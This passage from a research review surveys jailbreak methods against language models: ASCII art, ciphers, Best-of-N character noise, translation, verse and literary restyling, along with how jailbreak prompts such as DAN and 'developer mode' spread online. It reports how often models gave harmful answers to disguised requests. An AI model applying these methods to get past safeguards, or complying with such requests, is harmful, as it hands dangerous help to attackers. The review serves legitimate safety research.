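| Perplexity filter | 78% | 76% | 50% | 28% | 18% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 70% | 52% | 8% | 36% | 30% | 39% |
| Retokenization | 54% | 86% | 30% | 56% | 32% | 52% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect because few of the messages exceeded its limit. This may be because ASCII art, though it looks strange to a person, contains long runs of the same character, which are easy to predict.

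Paraphrasing was the most effective defence, probably because rewriting a message tends to spoil the drawing. It cut the number of requests Claude answered harmfully from 26 to four, so the paper's claim that ArtPrompt bypasses all the defences is too strong in that case. Harmful answers rose slightly on GPT-4 and Llama 2, by two and five requests respectively. On average, harm fell but the non-refusal rate rose from 84% to 91%, presumably because the models were answering rewritten requests that had lost their harmful word.

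Retokenization left the average attack success rate unchanged, but it protected GPT-3.5 and Claude to some extent while raising GPT-4's rate from 32% to 56%. Jiang and colleagues guess that the altered text was even less likely to trigger a refusal than the original drawing. A developer who tested this defence only on GPT-3.5 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-4.

### How far to trust the percentages

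Fifty requests give only rough estimates. If they are typical of harmful requests, GPT-4's 32% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 46%. The gap between the 1% for plain requests and the 52% average is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences between models, typefaces and defences could be.

The way the researchers chose typefaces also inflates the attack's measured success. For the one-typeface figures, they used the typeface with the highest success rate, apparently judged on the same requests. Some of that typeface's lead is due to luck, so it would probably do a little worse on new requests. Wei and colleagues rechecked their best methods on fresh requests, but the ASCII-art study has no equivalent check.

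The several-typeface figures seem to count a request as a success if any of its versions worked. If so, they measure how often an attacker succeeds after several attempts, and the extra attempts alone could explain the rise from 20% to 52% on Claude. The paper presents ArtPrompt as efficient because it needs only one "iteration", but this means one round of messages, which the attacker can send at the same time. The 36% average is a better estimate of the success rate for someone who tries once with a typeface picked in advance.

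All of these numbers also depend on how GPT-4 graded which replies were extremely harmful. GPT-4 was one of the models attacked, and the paper reports no check of its grades against human ones. The choice of judge can matter a lot. *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ASCII-art method on eleven open models with five automated judges, and at least one judge disagreed with the majority on 63% of the replies. One judge rated 62% of the replies to the attack as harmful, but also 42% of the replies to the same requests in plain English. A high success rate may therefore mean only that a model answers harmful requests even without the attack. ArtPrompt's plain-request test rules this out for the five models of 2024.

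### Later tests of ASCII art

Gu and colleagues also ran ArtPrompt on their eleven models. Their own method did at least as well as ArtPrompt according to four of the five judges, so even the ranking of the two attacks depends on the judge. All eleven models are open and ran without the extra filters of a commercial service, so the results can't show whether ArtPrompt still works on the leading chatbots.

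Other researchers have tested whether newer models can read ASCII art, usually without any harmful requests. In the four-choice test by Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly identified 56% of the drawings from their text, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. Gemini also improved between versions, from 33% to 51%. Progress was uneven across companies, and Claude Opus 4 scored only 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

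*ASCIIBench* used the same kind of test but got quite different scores. GPT-4o scored 75%, the newer but smaller GPT-5-mini 62%, and GPT-3.5 39%. GPT-4o's scores on the two tests differ so much partly because the tests use different drawings and average the results differently. Jia and colleagues also took their wrong answers from the same category as the right one, so a model had to tell a dog from other animals rather than from, say, a teapot.

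The closest successor to the 2024 reading test is Chong's, in which no model read a single string of 7 to 15 characters exactly from text. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with answers averaging 39% similarity to the correct string, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 19% and GPT-5.2 at about 13%. These results don't rule out progress since GPT-4 read 3% of its strings, because the new strings are much longer. A model that read each character correctly three times in four would get about half of two-character strings right, but only one in 18 ten-character strings. Chong had no human volunteers for comparison, and his paper gives the number of test strings as 500 in one place and 250 in another.

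Models do much better with simple diagrams. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gave models puzzles about the relative positions of objects. Most models answered more accurately from a plain ASCII layout than from a description in words. The characters in such a layout can act as labels, whereas in drawn lettering they matter only for the shape they form together. When the models drew the layouts themselves, they depicted only 12% to 50% of the relations correctly.

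Many chatbots now accept images, so they can avoid having to read a picture as a string of tokens. When Jia and colleagues showed GPT-5 the same drawings as images, its score rose from 56% to 88%. When given both the text and the image, GPT-5 scored slightly lower, at 86%, and the other leading models also did worse than with the image alone.

Models can also miss text in images. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on images that contain one piece of text in the outlines and another in the shading. People read the shaded text 96.3% of the time and no model exceeded 1%, although all six read the outlined text almost perfectly under the same instructions. When the researchers made the outlined text unreadable, the models could read the shaded text, so they evidently could see it before but defaulted to the more prominent text.

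ASCII art in an image poses a similar conflict between the small characters and the large shape they form. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes and Languages*, Hua and West (2026) showed eight models images of offensive words drawn in characters and asked what emotion each image conveyed. They counted a word as detected if the model called the image negative. This is an indirect measure and doesn't test whether a chatbot would refuse. On average, the models detected between 6% and 45% of the words, depending on the drawing style. Shrinking the image usually improved detection because the characters blurred together, which made the large letters easier to see.

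## How do other encodings and formats compare, and how do current models handle them?

A user can change the form of a request in at least five ways: by altering its characters, words, language or style, or by asking for the answer in an unusual format. Each change requires the model to do something different. The table applies them to a harmless question, "When does the library open?"

| What changes | Example | What the model must be able to do |
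|---|---|---|
| Characters | "open" becomes "rshq", with each letter moved three places along the alphabet | Recover the original letters |
| Words | "When can people first get into the place that lends books?" | Recognise a paraphrase, a misspelling or slang |
| Language | "Pryd mae'r llyfrgell yn agor?" (Welsh) | Understand the language and usually write in it |
| Style | "The books are waiting, row on row; when do the doors unlock? I'd like to know." | Find the question inside the verse |
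| Requested output | The plain question, with a request for the answer in Morse code | Write correctly in that format |

Rewriting a question as a poem is a looser kind of formatting trick than encoding it with a cipher. A cipher's rule turns "rshq" back into "open", but no rule recovers the original question from a poem, and a metaphor may change what the question means. A model that answers a poem may therefore simply have misread it.

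*From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) divides mismatched generalisation into two ways of escaping refusal training. "Domain transfer" moves a request into another notation, language or task format, such as Base64 or a rare language. "Obfuscation" garbles or splits the sensitive words, for example by scrambling their letters. Domain transfer depends on the notations a model learned in pretraining, while obfuscation depends on its tolerance for messy text, which it needs anyway to understand people who type badly.

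The fairest comparison tests the same requests in every form. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) does this with 440 harmful requests and 20 ways of rewriting them: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages other than English. Most studies test one type of rewriting on their own set of requests, so their results are hard to compare.

### Ciphers and altered characters

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions written in several ciphers and character codes. People first judged whether 50 replies in each form were natural and relevant. GPT-4 then graded the replies to 199 questions about crime as safe or unsafe, and human checks found its grades about 96% accurate.

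| Form of the question | Relevant replies, GPT-3.5 | Relevant replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe replies, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ASCII codes | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Atbash cipher | 0% | 24% | – | – |

ASCII codes are the numbers that computers store for letters and are unrelated to ASCII art. The Caesar cipher shifts each letter three places, and Atbash reverses the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *z*. A dash means that the model produced hardly any sensible replies to grade in that form.

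GPT-3.5 could not read three of the four disguises. GPT-4 could read most of them, and it gave unsafe answers to more than half of the questions in each form it could read.

These rates are well above the 34% that Wei and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with Base64, but the text surrounding the questions also pushed the model towards unsafe answers. In one control, which used part of that text without a cipher, GPT-4's unsafe rate was only 1%. In another condition, which kept the surrounding instructions but left every question in plain English, 70.9% of answers were unsafe, about the same as with the real ciphers. Much of the effect may therefore have come from competing objectives, and the study is weaker evidence about unreadable letters than it appears from its headline figures.

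In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a much cruder change. For each of 159 harmful requests, they randomly altered the letters and capitalization and sent new versions until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. They reviewed every apparent success by hand. The method worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers sent each request once, unaltered, Claude gave harmful answers to 0.6% and Gemini to none.

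The high percentages partly measure persistence. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. But persistence doesn't explain everything, because over 500 attempts the random changes worked on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the plain request did, depending on the model. An altered version that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so most successes were due to chance and a second user could not count on repeating them.

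In practice the success rate climbs more slowly than this formula predicts, because some requests are much harder than others. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to such curves, where ASR is the attack success rate and *a* and *b* are constants for each model:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

From the first 1,000 attempts, this formula predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the tested range are risky. Whatever the exact curve, a developer who had sent each request only once would have judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost perfectly safe.

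Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows subtler changes. A Cyrillic *о* looks the same as a Latin *o* but has a different number, and some characters are invisible. Swapping in the Cyrillic letter or adding an invisible character leaves the word "hello" looking normal to a person, but a tokenizer may split it into unfamiliar pieces, from which the model has to recover the word. A human moderator can see at once that text in a Caesar cipher is odd.

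In Yuan and colleagues' study, "Unicode" means writing out the number of each Chinese character, which produces an obvious code. The results therefore don't apply to look-alike or invisible characters, which leave the text readable to people. Averaged over 11 categories of harm, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 45.2% of the questions encoded as numbers and GPT-3.5 to 17.4%. In the crime category alone, GPT-3.5 had the higher rate, 26.6% against 10.7% for GPT-4, so a test limited to one kind of harm can mislead.

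### Words, languages and requested formats

Changing the words of a request is hard to separate from changing its argument, because a paraphrase can easily add an excuse or a story. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The two most effective used one model to rewrite the request for another. But one relies openly on persuasion, and the other, PAIR, often adds role play or emotional appeals, so their success is poor evidence about the effect of changing the words alone.

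Translating a prompt preserves its meaning but changes nearly every token. The mismatched generalisation hypothesis predicts that refusals will fail most often in low-resource languages, which have little text online and presumably few examples in refusal training.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating questions into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. They printed the opening of one alarming reply. Souly and colleagues put the same request to GPT-4 and printed three complete replies. All three began much like the published one, then continued with generic advice to make a plan, gather materials, build it and test it. One request isn't enough to overturn the 43% figure, but some of the other successes may have been equally empty. A model that writes a language badly may sound willing to help without providing anything useful.

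Two results discussed earlier are the most informative about the requested output format. GPT-4 refused less often when it had to reply in Base64, and Llama-3.1-8B refused less often when it had to answer with a letter. Writing an encoded reply takes a different ability from reading an encoded request, since a model can read Base64 adequately and still make mistakes when it has to write several paragraphs of it.

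### Verse and other styles on recent models

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested verse on 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their first 20 poems, which they wrote themselves in English and Italian, drew harmful answers 62% of the time.

Their second test is more reliable, because it is larger and pairs each poem with a prose original. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, an industry safety test, into verse. Across all 25 models, the success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse, with huge differences between companies:

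| Company or model family | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Verse works across many kinds of request but not on every model, so the word "universal" in the title is only half right. Verse raised the success rate in all 12 categories of harm, by between 25 and 45 percentage points. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the prose requests and only 0.6% of the poems.

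gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking graded the replies by majority vote. All three were among the 25 models tested, so they also graded their own replies, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the verse as well. People labelled 600 of the replies as a check. The graders counted a reply as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it gave no instructions, so the 43% may include some replies of little practical use. The poems also hide the request behind metaphor and often a small story, and Bisconti and colleagues did not test the effects of verse, metaphor and story separately. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discussed the work when it was a preprint without peer review.

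In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, extended the idea to five other literary and scholarly styles. They rewrote AILuminate requests in styles such as theological argument, bureaucratic prose and stream of consciousness, and tried them on 31 models. The plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones 55%. Success rates by style ranged from 37% for stream of consciousness to 65% for theological argument.

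OpenAI's models gave harmful answers to about 42% of these rewritten requests and Anthropic's to 17%, far above their rates for verse. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. More importantly, each rewritten request also included an analytical task, such as interpreting the text. Galisai and colleagues say their method exploits competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation, so OpenAI's 42% can't be attributed to style alone.

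The percentages also cover harms of very different severity. Advice about elections had the highest success rate, at 69%, while requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers succeeded 57% of the time.

Neither study tested encodings, so a low rate for verse doesn't show that GPT-5 or a Claude model would refuse the same request in Morse code. The 2026 Base64 results described earlier come from Qwen2.5 models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so they are a poor guide to how those systems handle Base64.

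### Why vulnerability can rise and then fall

For a disguised request to give an attacker what he wants, the model has to understand it, decline to refuse it, and then produce an answer that is good enough to use:

success = chance of understanding × chance of not refusing × chance that the answer is usable

The second chance applies only to requests that the model has understood, and the third only to those it has answered. The numbers in this example are invented:

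| Model | Understands | Does not refuse | Answer is usable | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 95% | 30% | about 3% |
| Middling | 80% | 60% | 60% | about 29% |
| Strong | 99% | 5% | 90% | about 4% |

The weak and strong models have almost the same success rate, even though the weak one can't read the request and the strong one reads it and refuses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) warns in its audit of small open models that a model that rarely fulfils requests in cipher may have failed to decode them.

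As models become more capable, the success rate falls only if refusal improves faster than reading and writing do. If the hypothetical strong model refused no more often than the mid-level one, its success rate would be about 53%, the highest of all.

Yuan and colleagues' figures for ASCII codes allow a rough check of the rising part. GPT-3.5 gave relevant replies to 48% of the questions and unsafe replies to 37.2%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that it gave unsafe replies to about 78% of the questions it understood. The same calculation gives 68% for GPT-4. By this estimate, GPT-4 was slightly better at refusing questions it understood, and its overall unsafe rate was higher only because it understood more of them. The two rates come from samples of different sizes, so a ten-point difference may mean little, but the jump in understanding from 48% to 100% is large.

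A smaller rise appears within the GPT-5 family, where GPT-5 nano gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests written in verse, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and the full GPT-5 to 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may not understand the metaphors, or may fall back on refusal when an input confuses them, but they did not test either explanation.

Where vulnerability has fallen, developers' safety work seems to be the reason. GPT-5 is far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and rarely answered harmful requests written in verse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship model released the same year as GPT-5, answered 67% of them. Bisconti and colleagues found that the company behind a model was a better predictor of its vulnerability than its size or capability.

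Reasoning ability doesn't guarantee more refusals either. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose step-by-step "thinking" users can switch on and off. The share of unsafe final answers was higher with thinking on at every size. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second increase was too small to rule out chance. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with thinking on or off.

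The first factor in the formula, the chance of understanding, also depends on context, because a model can guess a word it can't read, as in the ASCII-art attack. Suppose the invented weak model reads a disguised word 10% of the time and guesses it correctly from context in 60% of the remaining cases. Its chance of understanding is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64%, and the attack's success rate rises from 3% to about 18%.

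The factors are also linked when a model guesses at the request. It may understand the request well enough to answer but not well enough to trigger its refusal training. If it guesses wrong, it answers a different question, which a careless grader may still count as a successful jailbreak.

### When is an answer useful?

A reply that doesn't refuse may still be worthless to the person who asked. Souly and colleagues built their test, StrongREJECT, to measure the difference. It contains 313 harmful requests in six categories, and a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. That makes it fairly easy to tell a real answer from bluster. A grading model scores each reply:

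score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the scores for being specific and convincing run from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0 overall. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.5 overall.

Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT grader by paying five people to rate 1,361 replies, drawn from 17 jailbreak methods and four models. On a scale of 0 to 1, searching for stock refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's scores averaged 0.01 higher. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank the methods in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

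Most of the 37 methods did badly on the full test. On GPT-4o, only six scored above 0.30, and the best scored 0.74. But an attacker who tried every method and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged 0.95.

The poor answers might have been partial refusals, or the alterations might have confused the models. To find out which, Souly and colleagues sent the altered requests to Dolphin, an open model with its safety training removed, so any loss of quality had to come from the alterations. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions altered by each method. In both experiments, the methods that best avoided refusals from ordinary chatbots tended to produce worse answers. After reading the replies, the researchers thought that unusual encodings were especially damaging.

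StrongREJECT rewards answers for being specific and convincing, so a wrong answer can still score well. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics problems or multiple-choice biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct.

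The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's accuracy that it loses, counting only the questions it answers:

tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without refusal training

The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. Under PAIR, its accuracy fell to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with a long series of example dialogues. A direct instruction cancelling the order to refuse did not reduce it at all, so the loss came from particular jailbreaks and not from the refusal training.

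Translation is the closest of the eight methods to a formatting trick. Nikolić and colleagues tried Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest competition problems, translation cut the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 40%, from 44.5% to below 27%.

Larger models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones, and harder questions did not consistently lead to larger losses. Accuracy also fell when the refusals came from a commercial model's own safety training. The researchers reworded school math problems to mention bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them, and then applied the jailbreaks. Its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on equally odd problems about unicorns and magic potions.

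Souly and colleagues found that the methods best at avoiding refusals tended to lower answer quality the most, but Nikolić and colleagues saw no clear relationship. Eight methods is a small sample for detecting a trend, and the two groups tested different methods.

Nikolić and colleagues did not test encodings. A model that decodes Base64 perfectly recovers the original question, so it might lose little accuracy when it answers in English. A model that gets a few words wrong may solve a different problem. For encodings, the first and third factors in the formula probably rise together, which would make a capable model's rare failures to refuse more dangerous than a weak model's frequent ones.

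## Where do workarounds first appear, and how fast do they spread?

The fullest record comes from Shen and colleagues, who collected prompts that people posted online between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. Most jailbreaks started on Reddit or Discord. Many never reached other websites, and those that did usually took weeks. Later evidence is thinner, and some of the forums have since closed.

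### What people posted in the first year

Shen and colleagues searched three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three prompt-sharing websites, and two public datasets. These 14 sources held 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405, or about 9%, were jailbreaks.

| Platform | Sources | Jailbreak prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 425 | 30% |
| Discord | 6 | 469 | 33% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 | 509 | 36% |
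| Public datasets | 2 | 2 | under 1% |

The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels, counting a prompt as a jailbreak if someone had tagged it as one or posted it in a place meant for jailbreaks. As a check, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another. This suggests that people can recognise jailbreaks consistently, but it doesn't prove that the users' tags were right.

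Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreaks, 632 (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most contributors were amateurs, and they note that commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If those prompts were all different, 3% of the accounts supplied nearly a fifth of the collection. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its owner soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

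Shen and colleagues also report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. They compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other ("colour" and "color" are one edit apart). They then linked prompts that were similar enough and used a standard algorithm to sort the linked prompts into clusters. Each cluster is therefore a set of texts that people probably copied and edited from one another.

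About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small cluster appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while each of the 11 large clusters appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the prompts in small clusters worked less well before they disappeared.

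### The route from forum to website

The oldest large cluster consists of the original DAN prompt and its close variants. The first prompt in the cluster appeared on a subreddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other subreddits and Discord servers about a month later, on 9 February. The last variant in the collection dates from October 2023, shortly before an OpenAI update that blocked most of the jailbreaks the researchers tested.

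Other clusters usually followed the same route, from Reddit or Discord to the prompt-sharing websites. On average, a version of a prompt first appeared on a website 23 days after it had appeared on Reddit or Discord. Clusters that began on Discord tended to take longer. One, called "Anarchy", took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, because people on Discord asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. "Anarchy" was first seen on 3 April 2023, so it would have reached Reddit around 23 August, near the end of its known life. The last prompt in the cluster appeared on 9 September.

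Shen and colleagues write that jailbreak prompts "quickly proliferated" after ChatGPT's release. That fairly describes how soon people began writing them, but it describes the copying between platforms less well, since that took 23 days on average. A popular joke or video can cross the same platforms in a day. The average also covers only prompts that moved between platforms, and many clusters disappeared without spreading far.

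*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreaks change, points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A prompt that takes 23 days to reach a website could still arrive well before the next retrained model.

These dates record when someone posted a prompt in one of the 14 sources. An earlier version may have circulated in private messages or on a server that the researchers did not search. The dates also don't show how many people read or used each prompt.

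Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's new jailbreaks, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Most of these came from FlowGPT, a site where users tag and share prompts, which accounts for 405 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in the collection. Two of the large clusters appeared only there. Shen and colleagues think users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service, and used the forums more to advertise them.

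Later work by Piet and colleagues makes this shift look less alarming. To find universal jailbreaks, they went back to the data that Shen and colleagues had released, which held 2,674 entries after they removed duplicates. (This is more than the original 1,405, so the two studies evidently count entries differently.) They discarded 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT, because these were long role-play stories that each aimed to get sexual content from a weakly protected model. They kept only about 900 entries, roughly a third, as universal jailbreaks. Much of the growth on websites may therefore have been in erotic fiction rather than in prompts that someone could reuse to ask for dangerous information.

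### A website where users voted

JailbreakChat, another of the three websites, collected only jailbreaks. Anyone could submit a prompt, which appeared on the site after a brief check. Logged-in users could vote a prompt up if it worked or down if it didn't, and the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. These votes give a rough measure of popularity, which most forums lack.

Accounts differ on how long the site lasted. Shen and colleagues write that it stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues say someone maintained it until 2024. Both may be right if the site stayed online and open to votes but added few new prompts. The totals suggest this, since Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts from the site up to 27 April 2023, and Shen and colleagues found 79 there in all.

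The site's dates also may not show when prompts were written. Liu and colleagues list versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 of DAN with the same creation date, 25 February 2023. It is unlikely that someone wrote all three on one day, so this is probably the date a user uploaded them. Estimates of how fast prompts spread could be too high or too low if they rely on such dates.

Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site, saved between February and December 2023, to reconstruct how the votes changed. They had no record of which prompts people actually used, so they simulated it. They imagined novices, who pick from the prompts with the most votes, and experienced users, who pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. If *v* is a prompt's net vote count on a given day, the chance that a user picks prompt *i* is:

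novice: *v_i* ÷ Σ *v*

experienced user: (daily gain in *v_i*) ÷ Σ (daily gain in *v*)

Prompts with negative values count as zero. Suppose the site lists only two prompts. The older one has 900 votes and gains one a day, while the newer one has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices would choose the older prompt 90% of the time, and experienced users would choose it 10% of the time. Piet and colleagues assumed equal numbers of novices and experienced users, so the two prompts would be equally common. They drew ten prompts for each day in this way, for a total of about 3,000.

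To measure how much jailbreaks changed, Piet and colleagues trained a program to recognise the jailbreaks of the first month and tested it on later ones. It missed 0.2% of them at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly.

The conclusion is reasonable for the prompts on the site, but the method probably exaggerates it. The 3,000 samples contain only 76 different jailbreaks, so the later months repeat many texts from the earlier ones. Shen and colleagues report that the site took few new prompts after May. If so, its votes could not reflect many later jailbreaks. Vote totals also accumulate, which favours old prompts. On 9 June 2023, for instance, the top prompt supposedly switched on a hidden "developer mode", and Shen and colleagues had found prompts of that family as early as 8 February. The site's figures also can't show how quickly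 a new prompt caught on, because Piet and colleagues dated each one from the day its vote count peaked and ignored its earlier votes.

Evidence from real conversations also suggests slow change. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. Across 36 comparisons, the average Cliff's delta was 0.016, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means that neither group tends to score higher. Users' messages also did not become more complex over time, though one would expect jailbreak attempts to grow more elaborate if users and developers kept trying to outdo each other.

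Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the jailbreaks people posted were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and grew longer from month to month. The two findings can both be true, because length is only one aspect of complexity and people who publish prompts may be more ambitious than the average user.

### Discord in 2025

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) describe a newer collection in *PrompTrend*. Between January and May 2025, their software searched Reddit, Discord, X, the code-sharing site GitHub and several security forums for posts about ways around chatbots' safeguards. It found 352 candidates, and 198 prompts remained after they removed unreadable files and near-duplicates. They tested these prompts on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models.

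| Where the software found the prompt | Prompts | Success rate | Commonest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 (42.9%) | 2.8% | Psychological (52%) |
| Reddit | 62 (31.3%) | 2.1% | Role play (48%) |
| GitHub | 36 (18.2%) | 1.3% | Technical (67%) |
| Security forums | 15 (7.6%) | 1.7% | Mixed (41%) |

Gasmi and colleagues describe the 42.9% as jailbreaks "first seen" on Discord. This fits the 2023 pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the study is a snapshot. It records where the software found a prompt, which may not be where the prompt began. A diagram in the paper shows a hypothetical jailbreak spreading from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and X, and finally to Reddit. The researchers leave tracking real prompts to future work, so the study gives no updated figure to compare with the 23 days.

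Gasmi and colleagues found an overall success rate of only 2.0%, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Shen and colleagues had found that in 2023 the average large-cluster jailbreak worked on GPT-3.5 about 69% of the time. Better safety training probably explains some of the difference, but the tests were also very different. Gasmi and colleagues applied 71 alterations to each prompt, such as translating it or adding an emotional appeal, and some of these may have spoiled prompts that worked in their original form. They also put 45% of the replies in a neutral category for ambiguous or partly compliant answers, some of which would have counted as successes under a looser definition.

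The 2.0% also fits badly with the paper's results by risk level. Gasmi and colleagues sorted the prompts into low and moderate risk and reported success rates of 11.3% and 16.9%. Every prompt fell into one of these two groups, so the overall rate on the same tests would have to lie between those figures. The risk analysis used 22,152 of the 199,368 tests, which may explain the gap, but the true success rate remains in doubt. It is safer to conclude that most of the jailbreaks circulating in early 2025 failed most of the time on these models.

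### Bans and moves

The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and more than 229,000 by the time Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The ban notice cited a rule that, according to PiunikaWeb, usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Users said they had received no warning.

The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported on a WIRED magazine investigation into people who use chatbots to make fake images of women in bikinis. WIRED found that one Reddit user had posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to change her clothes, and that another user had done so. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it, and a spokesperson said the company had banned the subreddit where they appeared. This was apparently r/ChatGPTJailbreak, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the images led to the ban.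 WIRED also found in limited tests that basic requests in plain English could produce such images, so some of what people shared on jailbreak forums may not have required a jailbreak.

X changed its rules at about the same time. PiunikaWeb reports that X's terms of service from 15 January 2026 forbid jailbreaking and other prompts meant to override safety controls, and that users who break the rule can lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb says the two moves look like part of a coordinated effort by the platforms, but it offers no evidence that the companies consulted one another.

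Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that Reddit users were moving to Discord and that some were taking their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. If they stayed there, outsiders will find new jailbreaks harder to observe, because anyone could read the subreddit but a Discord server requires an invitation. The history of "Anarchy" shows that people on Discord can keep a prompt off public sites for months. The ban may therefore have slowed the spread of jailbreaks to casual users while making it harder for developers and researchers to learn about them early.

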